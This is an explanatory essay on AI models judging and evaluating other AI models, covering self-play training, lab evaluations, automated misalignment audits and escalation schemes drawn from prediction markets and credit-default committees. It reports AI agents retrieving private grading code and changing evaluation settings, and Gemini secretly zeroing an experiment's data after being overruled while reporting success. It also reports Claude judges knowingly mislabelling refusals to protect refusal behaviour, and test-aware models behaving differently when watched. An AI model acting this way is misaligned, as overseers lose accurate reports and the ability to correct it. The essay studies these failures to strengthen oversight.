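*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou et al., 2026) found that self-play research is concentrated in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema et al., 2026) extended self-play to reports, plans and other tasks with many acceptable answers.

SCOPE uses three copies of one model. The first reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it. The second must complete the task by searching for information, without being given the article. The third, the judge, writes marking criteria from the article and applies them. Training updates the first two copies but not the judge, so its standards cannot drift as the others improve. The difficulty part of the task writer's reward peaks when the answers meet half of the criteria on average and falls to zero when they meet all or none,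 so trivial tasks earn nothing for difficulty.

Kwan and colleagues compared SCOPE with training on about 9,000 curated prompts, most easily seen in the average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks and seven sets of short factual questions:

| Model | Open-ended: before | Curated prompts | SCOPE | Short answers: before | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
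| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

OpenAI models scored all the benchmarks, so the gains on open-ended tasks could partly reflect a style that language models score highly. The short-answer results are better evidence of real improvement, because those questions have definite answers and SCOPE never trained on that format.

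The frozen judge still needed other safeguards. It favoured long answers, and when the researchers removed a penalty for length, Qwen3-8B's open-ended score ended at 32.8, below its starting point of 37.7. When they removed the checks that each task was specific and based on its article, the task writer drifted towards generic tasks and the score ended at 37.4. Both variants kept pace with the full system for two rounds and dropped only in the third, so a two-round trial would have missed the problem.

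The quality of the judge depended mostly on its criteria. Varying the grader's size between 4 and 32 billion parameters changed the average score by only 0.7 points, but having a 4-billion-parameter model write the criteria lowered it by 2.8. The smaller model's criteria often left out facts from the article, so almost any answer on the right subject could pass.

By contrast, *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge along with the other two roles, using pairs of answers that the system itself labels as better and worse. For one kind of pair, the system assumes that an answer built from smaller subtasks is better than a direct one. In the first round, these labels matched the judgments of Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside check, only 21 percent of the time. They became reliable only in later rounds, once the model could solve the subtasks. Until then, most of the judge's useful training had to come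 from another kind of pair.

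## AI inside the laboratories' evaluations of AI

Self-play is mostly a subject of research papers, but AI companies also use language models to test the models they release. Anthropic describes how in its system cards, the reports on tests and results that it publishes with new models.

### A model that debugged its own tests

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure built to measure its capabilities.

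Anthropic did not think the risk was significant, because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence presumably came from evaluations that the model had helped to debug. But Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in trial use, and outside testers ran their own assessments.

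Both reasons concern deliberate sabotage, but a model can distort a score without a hidden goal. Suppose it passes 70 of 100 programming tasks, fails 20 and runs out of time on 10 because the test software is slow. Its score is 70 percent if the timeouts count as failures. If the model is asked to fix the software and discards those 10 tasks as invalid, its score rises to 78 percent. Either choice might be defensible, but the model would be deciding how to score its own work.

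A low score on a test for dangerous capabilities is convenient for the developer. Anthropic checks whether a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, an ability that would trigger further safeguards. Opus 4.6's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level at which the company could no longer easily rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. This limited the effect that a fault in the test software could have had on the decision, but outsiders can't rerun the survey as they could a benchmark.

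Peter Wildeford, quoted in a review of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail but called for independent evaluators with real authority.

Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 evaluation work. By contrast, OpenAI agents under evaluation in July 2026 changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). Tighter security could have stopped those agents from taking over part of the judge's role, but it offers no protection when the developer has given the model that role.

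### Claude models that check other Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes several uses of AI in evaluation. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 read the new model's transcripts during training and marked those in which the model reasoned about a grader that its instructions had not mentioned. The model did this in most of the long programming tasks at the start of one stage of training, and in about 5 percent of alignment-related exercises at the end.

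An older model, Mythos 5, also reviewed a near-final draft of the card's alignment section. Anthropic gave it access to many internal discussions and asked whether the draft misrepresented them or left out important concerns. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and "unusually candid", but objected to some omissions. The draft described one incident that an outside partner had reported, but mentioned two related observations only in aggregate. It also left out some blind spots that staff had identified in the company's automated audit.

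Anthropic published the review with its replies. It said that it needed outside approval to describe the two observations, and that no feasible number of tests could characterise very rare behaviour well. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also contains a review by Claude.

The objections are the most useful part of the review, because readers learn from them about omissions they could not have discovered themselves. The approval is weaker evidence, because the same company trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided whether to publish its opinion. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 marks a transcript a little less strictly if the prompt names Claude as its author, a bias the company had last seen in Opus 4.7. This is a small instance of the self-bias measured in translation tests, and it would matter if Mythos 5.1 graded its successors.

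Experts still reviewed hundreds of transcripts by hand for this assessment, but the company generated tens of thousands. Even if all the reviewed transcripts came from that set, the experts read at most about one in twenty of those generated.

Early in the training run, human readers found that some computer-use exercises rewarded the model for guessing passwords. Anthropic had checked its exercises for such loopholes, but partly with older models that were not capable enough to find them. A full audit then flagged about half of the computer-use exercises because they rewarded cheating or left room for it, and the company removed them from later runs. It has since found that weaker models detect more loopholes when given much more computing time.

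Outside evaluators, not these internal tests, caught the recent incidents in which Claude models overstepped limits during cybersecurity evaluations. Partly because of those incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

### How an automated audit works

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one language model to test another in a simulated workplace. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used it to look for harmful behaviour in models from six companies.

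Human researchers imagine situations in which an AI agent could do harm, then write instructions for simulating them. In one scenario, the tested model is the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment on another model, and the project lead has overruled it.

A second model, the auditor, then plays the colleagues and simulates the files and tools. The tested model reads messages, runs commands and answers questions as if it were at work, until the auditor ends the conversation. The researchers read the transcripts, revise the scenario and pick out the clearest examples of harmful behaviour.

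To estimate how often the behaviour occurs, they fix the scenario and run it 20 times with each model. GPT-5.5 then sorts each transcript into a category, such as covert sabotage or compliance. In the scenario above, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. In one run, it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention, and it did so once.

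Here too, the judge was one of the tested models, so GPT-5.5 judged its own transcripts. It does not seem to have excused its own behavior in every case. In a scenario about a company founder hiding a payment to himself, GPT-5.5 flagged record tampering in 13 of its own 20 runs. That count can't show whether it missed other cases.

Lynch and colleagues give margins of error that account for the small number of runs but not for the judge's mistakes. Even if the judge made no mistakes, 11 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 34 to 74 percent. The judge's errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. In a scenario about leaking confidential safety results, the judge flagged one leak in 20 runs for each of six models. A judge that wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless transcripts would flag one run per model on average even if nothing had leaked. The researchers have published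 the transcripts, so anyone can check those six.

Anthropic runs a similar but larger audit on its own models. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, people write about 1,150 scenarios, an investigator model conducts 2,300 sessions with each tested model, and a separate model scores the behaviour on roughly 30 measures. The investigator can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, so one session may contain dozens of attempts. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it publicly cited its automated assessment as showing a low level of misaligned behaviour.

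### When the judge knows what its label is for

Lynch and colleagues found that a language model can favour a verdict because of its consequences, even though the model has no financial stake in it. Hall and others see language models as neutral judges for prediction markets because they lack such a stake.

The researchers collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems or to work on a surveillance system. Claude models played the auditor in 15 of these, including five in which the auditor was Sonnet 4.6 itself. Other models then judged whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions. The researchers treated "non-compliant" as the right answer for all 18, although they concede that a few are debatable.

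In one version of the prompt, the judge learned that developers would use non-compliant transcripts to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Another version left this sentence out. Each judge gave 90 verdicts per version, with these shares wrongly marked "compliant":

| Judge | Told that the label will discourage refusals | Not told how the label will be used |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
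| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |

When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a "compliant" label would discourage obedience, Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3.3 percent. The transcripts were the same, so misreading them can't explain the difference. In their written reasoning, some judges acknowledged that the model had refused, then chose the false label because the true one would train future models not to refuse.

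GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 mislabelled between 1 and 14 percent of transcripts when told the consequence. They may not be more reliable than Claude models in general, because the researchers chose subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important. A different set of transcripts might have led the other models to mislabel more often.

A stricter definition of compliance lowered the Claude judges' error rates to between 7 and 23 percent, though most of them then often declined to give either label. When given the original definition and an explicit option to abstain, the judges mostly abstained. None of them gave the correct label, and Sonnet 4.6 still gave the false one in 27 percent of cases.

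The researchers also asked Petri's auditor to label the tested model at the end of an audit, which a separate judge normally does. When told that a "non-compliant" label would train away the refusal, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, none of the three models gave a wrong label.

Developers can therefore reduce this bias easily by not telling the judge how they will use its label. In the remaining errors, shown in the right-hand column, the judge mostly exploited the loose definition, for example by treating a refusal as compliance with a higher rule. The experiment had two separate problems: a judge with a stake in the result and a vague criterion.

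### Testing a model until it passes

Developers test many versions of a model during training and use the results to decide what to change. Critics argue that this selects for models that pass the tests, and that these models may not be safe. A model could learn to behave well only in situations like those tested, or it could recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere.

Suppose an unsafe version has a 10 percent chance of passing all the tests by luck. If a developer tests ten such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Versions from the same training run resemble one another, so the real chance would be lower, but a pass after many attempts is still weaker evidence of safety than a pass on the first attempt.

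The problem mainly affects tests of whether a model behaves well. Repeated testing for dangerous capabilities, however, can make the assessment more cautious. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and used the highest score any of them achieved.

Anthropic researchers have replied that their assessments rely mostly on searching for new ways to make a model misbehave, rather than on a fixed list of questions. They say they give less weight to tests used heavily in training, and that an earlier version of a deceptive model would probably have slipped up. They concede that searches ultimately have the same weakness as fixed tests, since a developer can keep training until its best search finds nothing. Anthropic now states that, except where marked, the evaluations in its alignment assessment share no tools, prompts or detailed scenarios with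 training. This makes it harder for a model to pass by memorising cases, but the company can still use the evaluation results to choose among versions of a model.

A developer could reserve some tests for the final version. If that version failed, the developer would presumably fix the problem and test again, and the reserved tests would then be guiding training too. To avoid this, the developer would need new tests for each attempt.

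New tests don't help if the model recognises them as tests. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, a judge model concluded from Mythos 5.2's internal activity that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

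Researchers can at least partly measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which a simulated workplace gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail someone. The model never did so in the ordinary test, but it did about 7 percent of the time when the researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

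## Escalation and human arbitration

Escalation means passing a contested or uncertain verdict to a slower and more trusted judge. On Polymarket, for example, a second dispute over a question sends it to UMA's voters. Escalation is an obvious safeguard for a model that grades its own answers, because people would need to review only the doubtful cases. How well it works depends on what triggers it, who may trigger it, who then decides, and what that decision can still undo.

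### How existing systems escalate

On Polymarket, the vote comes before the payout, so it can still stop a wrong answer, but traders have no further appeal.

Augur, an older blockchain prediction market, allows several rounds of challenges. Anyone who disagrees with the current answer can stake tokens on another one, and the required bond grows with each round. If the bond reaches a set share of all Augur's tokens, the system forks into one copy for each possible answer, and holders choose which copy to move their tokens to. The copy that attracts the most tokens settles the disputed market. Holders have a reason to choose the true answer, because few people would want to trade on a copy built on a false one. But a fork disrupts every open market, so it is a last resort. Liu and colleagues still class Augur with UMA, since token holders make the final decision in both.

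Reality.eth, an oracle that other blockchain programs can use, also relies on rising bonds. Anyone can replace the current answer by posting at least double the previous bond. A bond that starts at $100 reaches $102,400 after ten doublings, so a trader with $1,000 at stake soon has to drop out. That trader can instead pay a fee to have an arbitrator decide. The question's author names the arbitrator at the start, so this protection depends on the author choosing well.

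Kleros, a blockchain court that can act as such an arbitrator, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its tokens, with better odds for those who stake more. The losing side can pay to appeal to a jury about twice as large. Jurors who voted against the final ruling lose part of their stake.

Larger juries make it harder for a minority to win by luck. Someone with 30 percent of the stake would control a majority of a three-seat jury about 22 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for seven seats and 5 percent for fifteen. If someone holds more than half the stake, though, a larger jury makes them more likely to control the majority.

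Kalshi escalates ambiguous cases only internally, to its Outcome Review Committee.

| | Trigger | Who may trigger it | Who decides | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMA, for Polymarket | A second dispute | Anyone who posts a bond | Token holders | A proposed answer, before payout |
| Augur | A larger bond on another answer | Anyone with enough tokens | Token holders, by fork if necessary | The current answer, before payout |
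| Reality.eth | A fee for arbitration | Anyone who pays it | The arbitrator named in the question | The current answer, before it becomes final |
| Kleros | A fee for an appeal | The losing side or its backers | A larger random jury | The previous jury's ruling |
| Kalshi | An ambiguous outcome | The exchange | Its Outcome Review Committee | The staff's decision, before payout |

### The committees that rule on defaults

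The market for credit default swaps has a longer record of arbitration. In a swap, the seller compensates the buyer if a company or government defaults on its debt or suffers another specified "credit event". Buyers once had to prove the event to each seller separately, and one seller's refusal could hold up a chain of linked contracts. Since 2009, a party to a contract has been able to ask one of five regional Determinations Committees for a ruling. If the committee accepts the question, its ruling binds everyone with a standard contract.

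Each committee can have up to ten dealers, mainly banks, and five investment firms. The law firm Linklaters reviewed the system for the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body. The resulting report, ISDA's *The Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), found that members often have a financial interest in the matters they decide. Lawyers vote instead of traders, but the rules allow those lawyers to know their firm's position and don't stop its traders from trying to influence them. A member must vote even if it has a conflict of interest, unless the case concerns the member itself or an affiliate.

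Most of the regulators Linklaters interviewed called these conflicts their main concern. One pointed out that the banks involved in setting LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, also had conflict-of-interest policies, but the rate was still manipulated.

Linklaters does not suggest that conflicts have influenced any decision, but ISDA had asked it not to review the substance of the decisions, so this is only weak reassurance. People interviewed for the review generally thought the committees reached the right results, but nine of the organisations consulted were themselves members. With UMA, journalists could at least use the public voting record to count the voters who had bet on a question.

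Some rulings need 80 percent of the votes. If a committee falls short, three outside specialists hear both sides and decide. The committees had used this procedure only four times by 2024, although they received 142 questions in the last five years alone. This is partly because many questions were straightforward and partly because the procedure is cumbersome. Simon Firth, who led the review, explains in the financial magazine IFR's *Lawyers welcome CDS panel proposals* that the committee first has to hold a full debate and a vote.

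Members may also avoid open disagreement. Some people told Linklaters that members were reluctant to cast a minority vote because other firms had accused past dissenters of voting for their own profit. If voters feel pressure to agree, a rule that escalates only split votes will miss disagreements they don't express.

Linklaters proposed adding independent members, such as retired judges, and letting a simple majority refer a hard question to an independent panel before any vote. It suggested three such members so that together they could block an 80 percent majority. But most committees had twelve voting members at the time, and twelve out of fifteen is exactly 80 percent, so the three would have been one vote short.

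Independent judges also cost money. In IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025), another lawyer, Paul Allan, warned that retired English judges are neither easy nor cheap to find. Firth thought enough of them would take the role if lawyers prepared the evidence in advance.

The industry has since moved towards separating the roles. ISDA (2025) proposed a governance committee that would adopt the rules but take no part in rulings, and the committee began work that July. ISDA (2026) announced S&P Global Market Intelligence as the independent administrator and reported an agreement to move towards a decision-making body without market participants.

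### A vote with a reviewer behind it

Liu and colleagues propose keeping a vote for routine disputes and adding a reviewer who can punish the voters. Proposals and challenges work as they do on UMA. After a challenge, the protocol uses the value of all open positions to estimate the most an attacker could gain, then calculates how much stake must back the vote. It offers a reward, and voters decide how much stake to risk on that market. The vote goes ahead only if they commit at least the required amount.

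The market pays out as soon as the vote decides it, but the winning voters' stake stays locked for a set period (48 hours in the simulations). During that time, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the winning side voted for a false answer, the payout stands, but those voters lose their stake, which goes to compensate the traders they harmed.

With a 65 percent threshold, a market with $1 million in open positions would need about $1.54 million of stake. If a group forced through a false answer, the reviewer could then take at least as much from the group as the group had gained.

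Voters can commit the same stake to several markets, so the protocol also limits the combined load. A voter with $1 million could fully back either of two markets that each need $600,000, but not both at once.

Voters share the reward in proportion to their stakes, and each voter's share has to cover their cost of checking the evidence. Suppose a market needs $500,000 of stake, one voter has $400,000, another has $200,000, and each would spend $1 on checking. The market needs both voters, and the smaller one receives a third of the reward, so the reward must be at least $3.

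Liu and colleagues estimated the rewards for past Polymarket disputes, after excluding 24 markets for which UMA's voters had too little stake. They ran 1,000 simulations per market at each of three average costs of checking:

| Average cost of checking | What it represents | Reward sufficient for 99% of admitted markets |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | A check with AI help | About $20 |
| $1 | About 5 minutes of a person's time | About $120 |
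| $4 | About 20 minutes of a person's time | About $480 |

They say that one forfeited $750 bond would cover any of these rewards, but this is true only if the voters can have the whole bond. UMA gives half to the successful disputer, and the remaining $375 would not cover the $480 reward.

The human costs are also based on pay of $12 an hour, a recommended minimum for participants in online studies. The required reward rises in proportion to the cost of checking. If a specialist charged $60 an hour, a 20-minute check would cost $20, and the reward required for the same 99 percent of markets would be about $2,400. These figures exclude the reviewer's fee and what voters could have earned on their locked stake.

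Rewards are low partly because one or a few large voters can often supply all the stake a market needs. The protocol therefore does not reduce the concentration of voting power found on UMA. It relies on the reviewer to keep those voters honest.

The security proof assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result in time and that the reviewer always punishes the right voters. If the chance of both happening is *d*, the stake must be 1/*d* times as large to make an attack unprofitable on average. With *d* at 0.8, the $1 million market would need a stake of about $1.92 million. A corrupt reviewer could also take honest voters' stake, and increasing the stake would not prevent this.

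A language model has no stake to confiscate if it gives a wrong verdict, so a developer would need to review its verdicts before using them. The developer can correct a published score, but if it has already used a wrong verdict as a training reward, it may have to return to an earlier version of the model to remove the effect.

### Letting AI judges refer their doubtful cases

In an article for a16z crypto, Hall proposes that people set the rules for AI judges instead of deciding individual cases. Kota has people decide the cases that are difficult for the models. His rule accepts an answer without human review only if all three models agree and their average confidence meets a cut-off of 0.91.

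Kota's percentages imply these counts for the majority vote on his 1,189 Kalshi questions:

| Models' answers | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 551 | 12 | 97.87% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 313 | 102 | 75.42% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 122 | 89 | 57.82% |
| All | 1,189 | 986 | 203 | 82.93% |

The rule would settle 47 percent of the questions automatically. On the other 626, the majority vote was right 435 times, or 69.5 percent. Kota's best overall figure, 83.43 percent, comes from the confidence-weighted vote. The two methods can differ only when the models disagree, so the 97.87 percent applies to both, and the weighted vote's accuracy on the other 626 is 70.4 percent.

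The rule would refer 191 of the 203 wrong answers to people. If they decided every referred case correctly, overall accuracy would be 99 percent. If they were right 95 percent of the time, they would make about 31 mistakes, and overall accuracy would be 96.4 percent. Kota did not have people judge the referred cases, so their actual accuracy is unknown.

Confidence is essential to the rule. Referring only the split votes would reduce the cases people review from 626 to 211, but it would miss 114 wrong answers, more than half of the total. When the models disagreed, however, Kota could learn almost nothing from their confidence, since the majority was right in 57 percent of the confident splits and 58 percent of the others.

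The 97.87 percent accuracy may not hold elsewhere. Kota took the cut-off from the median confidence on the same questions he used to test the rule. Even if all the questions were independent, 12 errors in 563 would be compatible with a true error rate between about 1.2 and 3.7 percent. They were not fully independent, because 486 of the markets supplied more than one question each. A developer would need to test the cut-off on new questions and retest it after changing any of the models.

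### What human review costs

The expert who audited FutureSearch's questions averaged 13 minutes on each, even with AI assistance. At that rate, the cost of reviewing the 1,499 questions depends heavily on which ones people check:

| Questions checked by people | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,499 | 325 |
| The same share that Kota's rule refers | 789 | 171 |
| Those on which the three Gemini agents disagreed | 131 | 28 |
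| A random sample | 100 | 22 |

At $60 an hour, having an expert check every question would cost about $19,500, and checking only the 131 on which the agents disagreed would cost about $1,700. The second figure is probably too low, because it uses the 13-minute average from a random sample, and questions the agents disagree on are likely to be harder. The slowest question took the expert 55 minutes. If all 131 took that long, checking them would take 120 hours.

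People have less reason to let a model choose which answers they review when the test is small, because doing so saves them little time. A shop's staff, for example, could check 100 answers about a single returns policy in an afternoon.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot remove errors that agents share. A defective question could reach their second judge only if the Gemini agents disagreed about its answer.

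Varying the judges helps somewhat. Two of the three Gemini agents had the same prompt and disagreed on 70 questions. Each disagreed with the third, which had a different prompt, on 100 to 102 questions. Part of that increase may be noise, and all three used the same model. Asking one model the same question three times would probably produce even fewer useful warnings.

Training against one judge can make the problem worse, since in Zhou's experiments it led other judges to accept more wrong answers too. A rule that refers cases to people when judges disagree would then refer fewer cases, while a larger share of the accepted answers would be wrong.

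Appeals to people fail as a check on a model that grades its own answers because the model chooses what to appeal. It gains nothing by objecting when it has passed a wrong answer, so it could appeal only its failures. If people corrected only the grades it appealed, its score could only go up, even if every correction was right.

People may also accept a persuasive mistake once it reaches them. Kota cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people made decisions with an AI's advice. Their decisions were no more accurate when they saw the AI's explanations than when they saw only its confidence, because the explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The result predates today's more fluent models and does not show how often a specialist with time to check the sources would be fooled.

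Reviewers should probably see the question and sources before the model's reasoning. They could write down their own answer first, as Zhou's most reliable AI judges did, and then compare it with the model's. This might help people too, but they would have to work through each case in full instead of skimming an explanation.

### Random audits

A random audit can find mistakes that no judge flagged, because it also checks verdicts that no one doubted. If a share *e* of the verdicts is wrong, carefully checking *n* of them at random finds at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With 2 percent of verdicts wrong, 100 checks have an 87 percent chance of finding an error.

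Even if 100 checks found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, so the checks would not prove that the verdicts are reliable. An audit also leaves most of the errors in place. The four errors that FutureSearch's expert found imply dozens more among the unchecked questions. Halving the range of the estimated error rate would take about four times as many checks, or 87 hours.

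Combining audits with referral makes sense. People would decide the doubtful cases and also check a random sample of those the judges confidently accepted. If the sample contained too many errors, the developer would lower the share of cases settled automatically.

In training, audits could also discourage false passes. Suppose a wrong answer that passes earns one point, and people audit 5 percent of passes. The penalty for a detected error would have to exceed 19 points to make the expected reward negative (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0). If auditors missed half the errors they checked, the penalty would have to exceed 39 points. Penalties that large could make a model too cautious, especially if auditors sometimes rejected correct answers.

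### Paying someone to object

A developer could recreate the losing trader's role by paying an outsider for each error they prove. The payment has to cover the cost of searching. At $12 an hour, a 13-minute check costs $2.60. If 5 percent of verdicts are wrong, someone checking at random finds one error in every 20 checks on average, at a cost of $52. If only 1 percent are wrong, the cost rises to $260. A fixed bounty of $100 would stop attracting challengers once errors became that rare, even though the remaining errors might still be serious.

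An AI challenger would be much cheaper. At $0.20 a check, finding each error would cost an average of $4 if one judgment in 20 were wrong and the challenger recognised every error. But it might make the same mistakes as the judge, or learn to win cases it should lose, as the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment did before the researchers limited the length of its arguments.

Developers could plant known errors among the verdicts to give human challengers a steady income and measure what share of errors they catch. If a challenger found 15 of 20 planted errors and 6 real ones, a rough estimate would be 8 real errors in total (6/0.75). The estimate would be too low if the real errors were more persuasive than the planted ones.

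Challengers need access to the questions, answers and sources, and they need someone independent to rule on their claims. If the tested model decides whether a challenge succeeds, it can reject the challenge for the same reason it passed the answer.

### Who reviews, and what they may annul

The reviewer should not have written the test and should not gain from a high score. An employee whose product launch depends on the result has a conflict of interest, much like a bank ruling on a default that would cost it money. Independence also requires that the company not control the reviewer's pay or appointment, since a company that can replace a strict reviewer can select for lenient ones.

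Some of the remedies for the default committees would take very little effort. ISDA's review recommended that voters not know their firm's net position or discuss the merits of a case with the firm's traders. The reviewer of an AI test need not know which model gave an answer, how close that model is to the pass mark, or what a failure would delay. Claude judges mislabelled far fewer refusals when Lynch and colleagues did not tell them how developers would use the labels.

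Reviewers also need to be able to say that a question has no fair answer. Kota's prompts forced each model to choose "Yes" or "No", even when the evidence was missing. He suggests adding an option to abstain, so that a case with one "Yes" and two abstentions would go to a person instead of counting as a verdict. This could expose some of the unanimous mistakes, if the models recognise when evidence is missing.

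Annulment can also be abused. If the shop's model scored 94 out of 100 and someone annulled three of its six failures, the score would rise to 96.9 percent without any change in the model's answers. To prevent this, reviewers could decide whether a question is valid before they see the answer or the verdict. The developer could also report the number of annulments and the score with and without the annulled questions.
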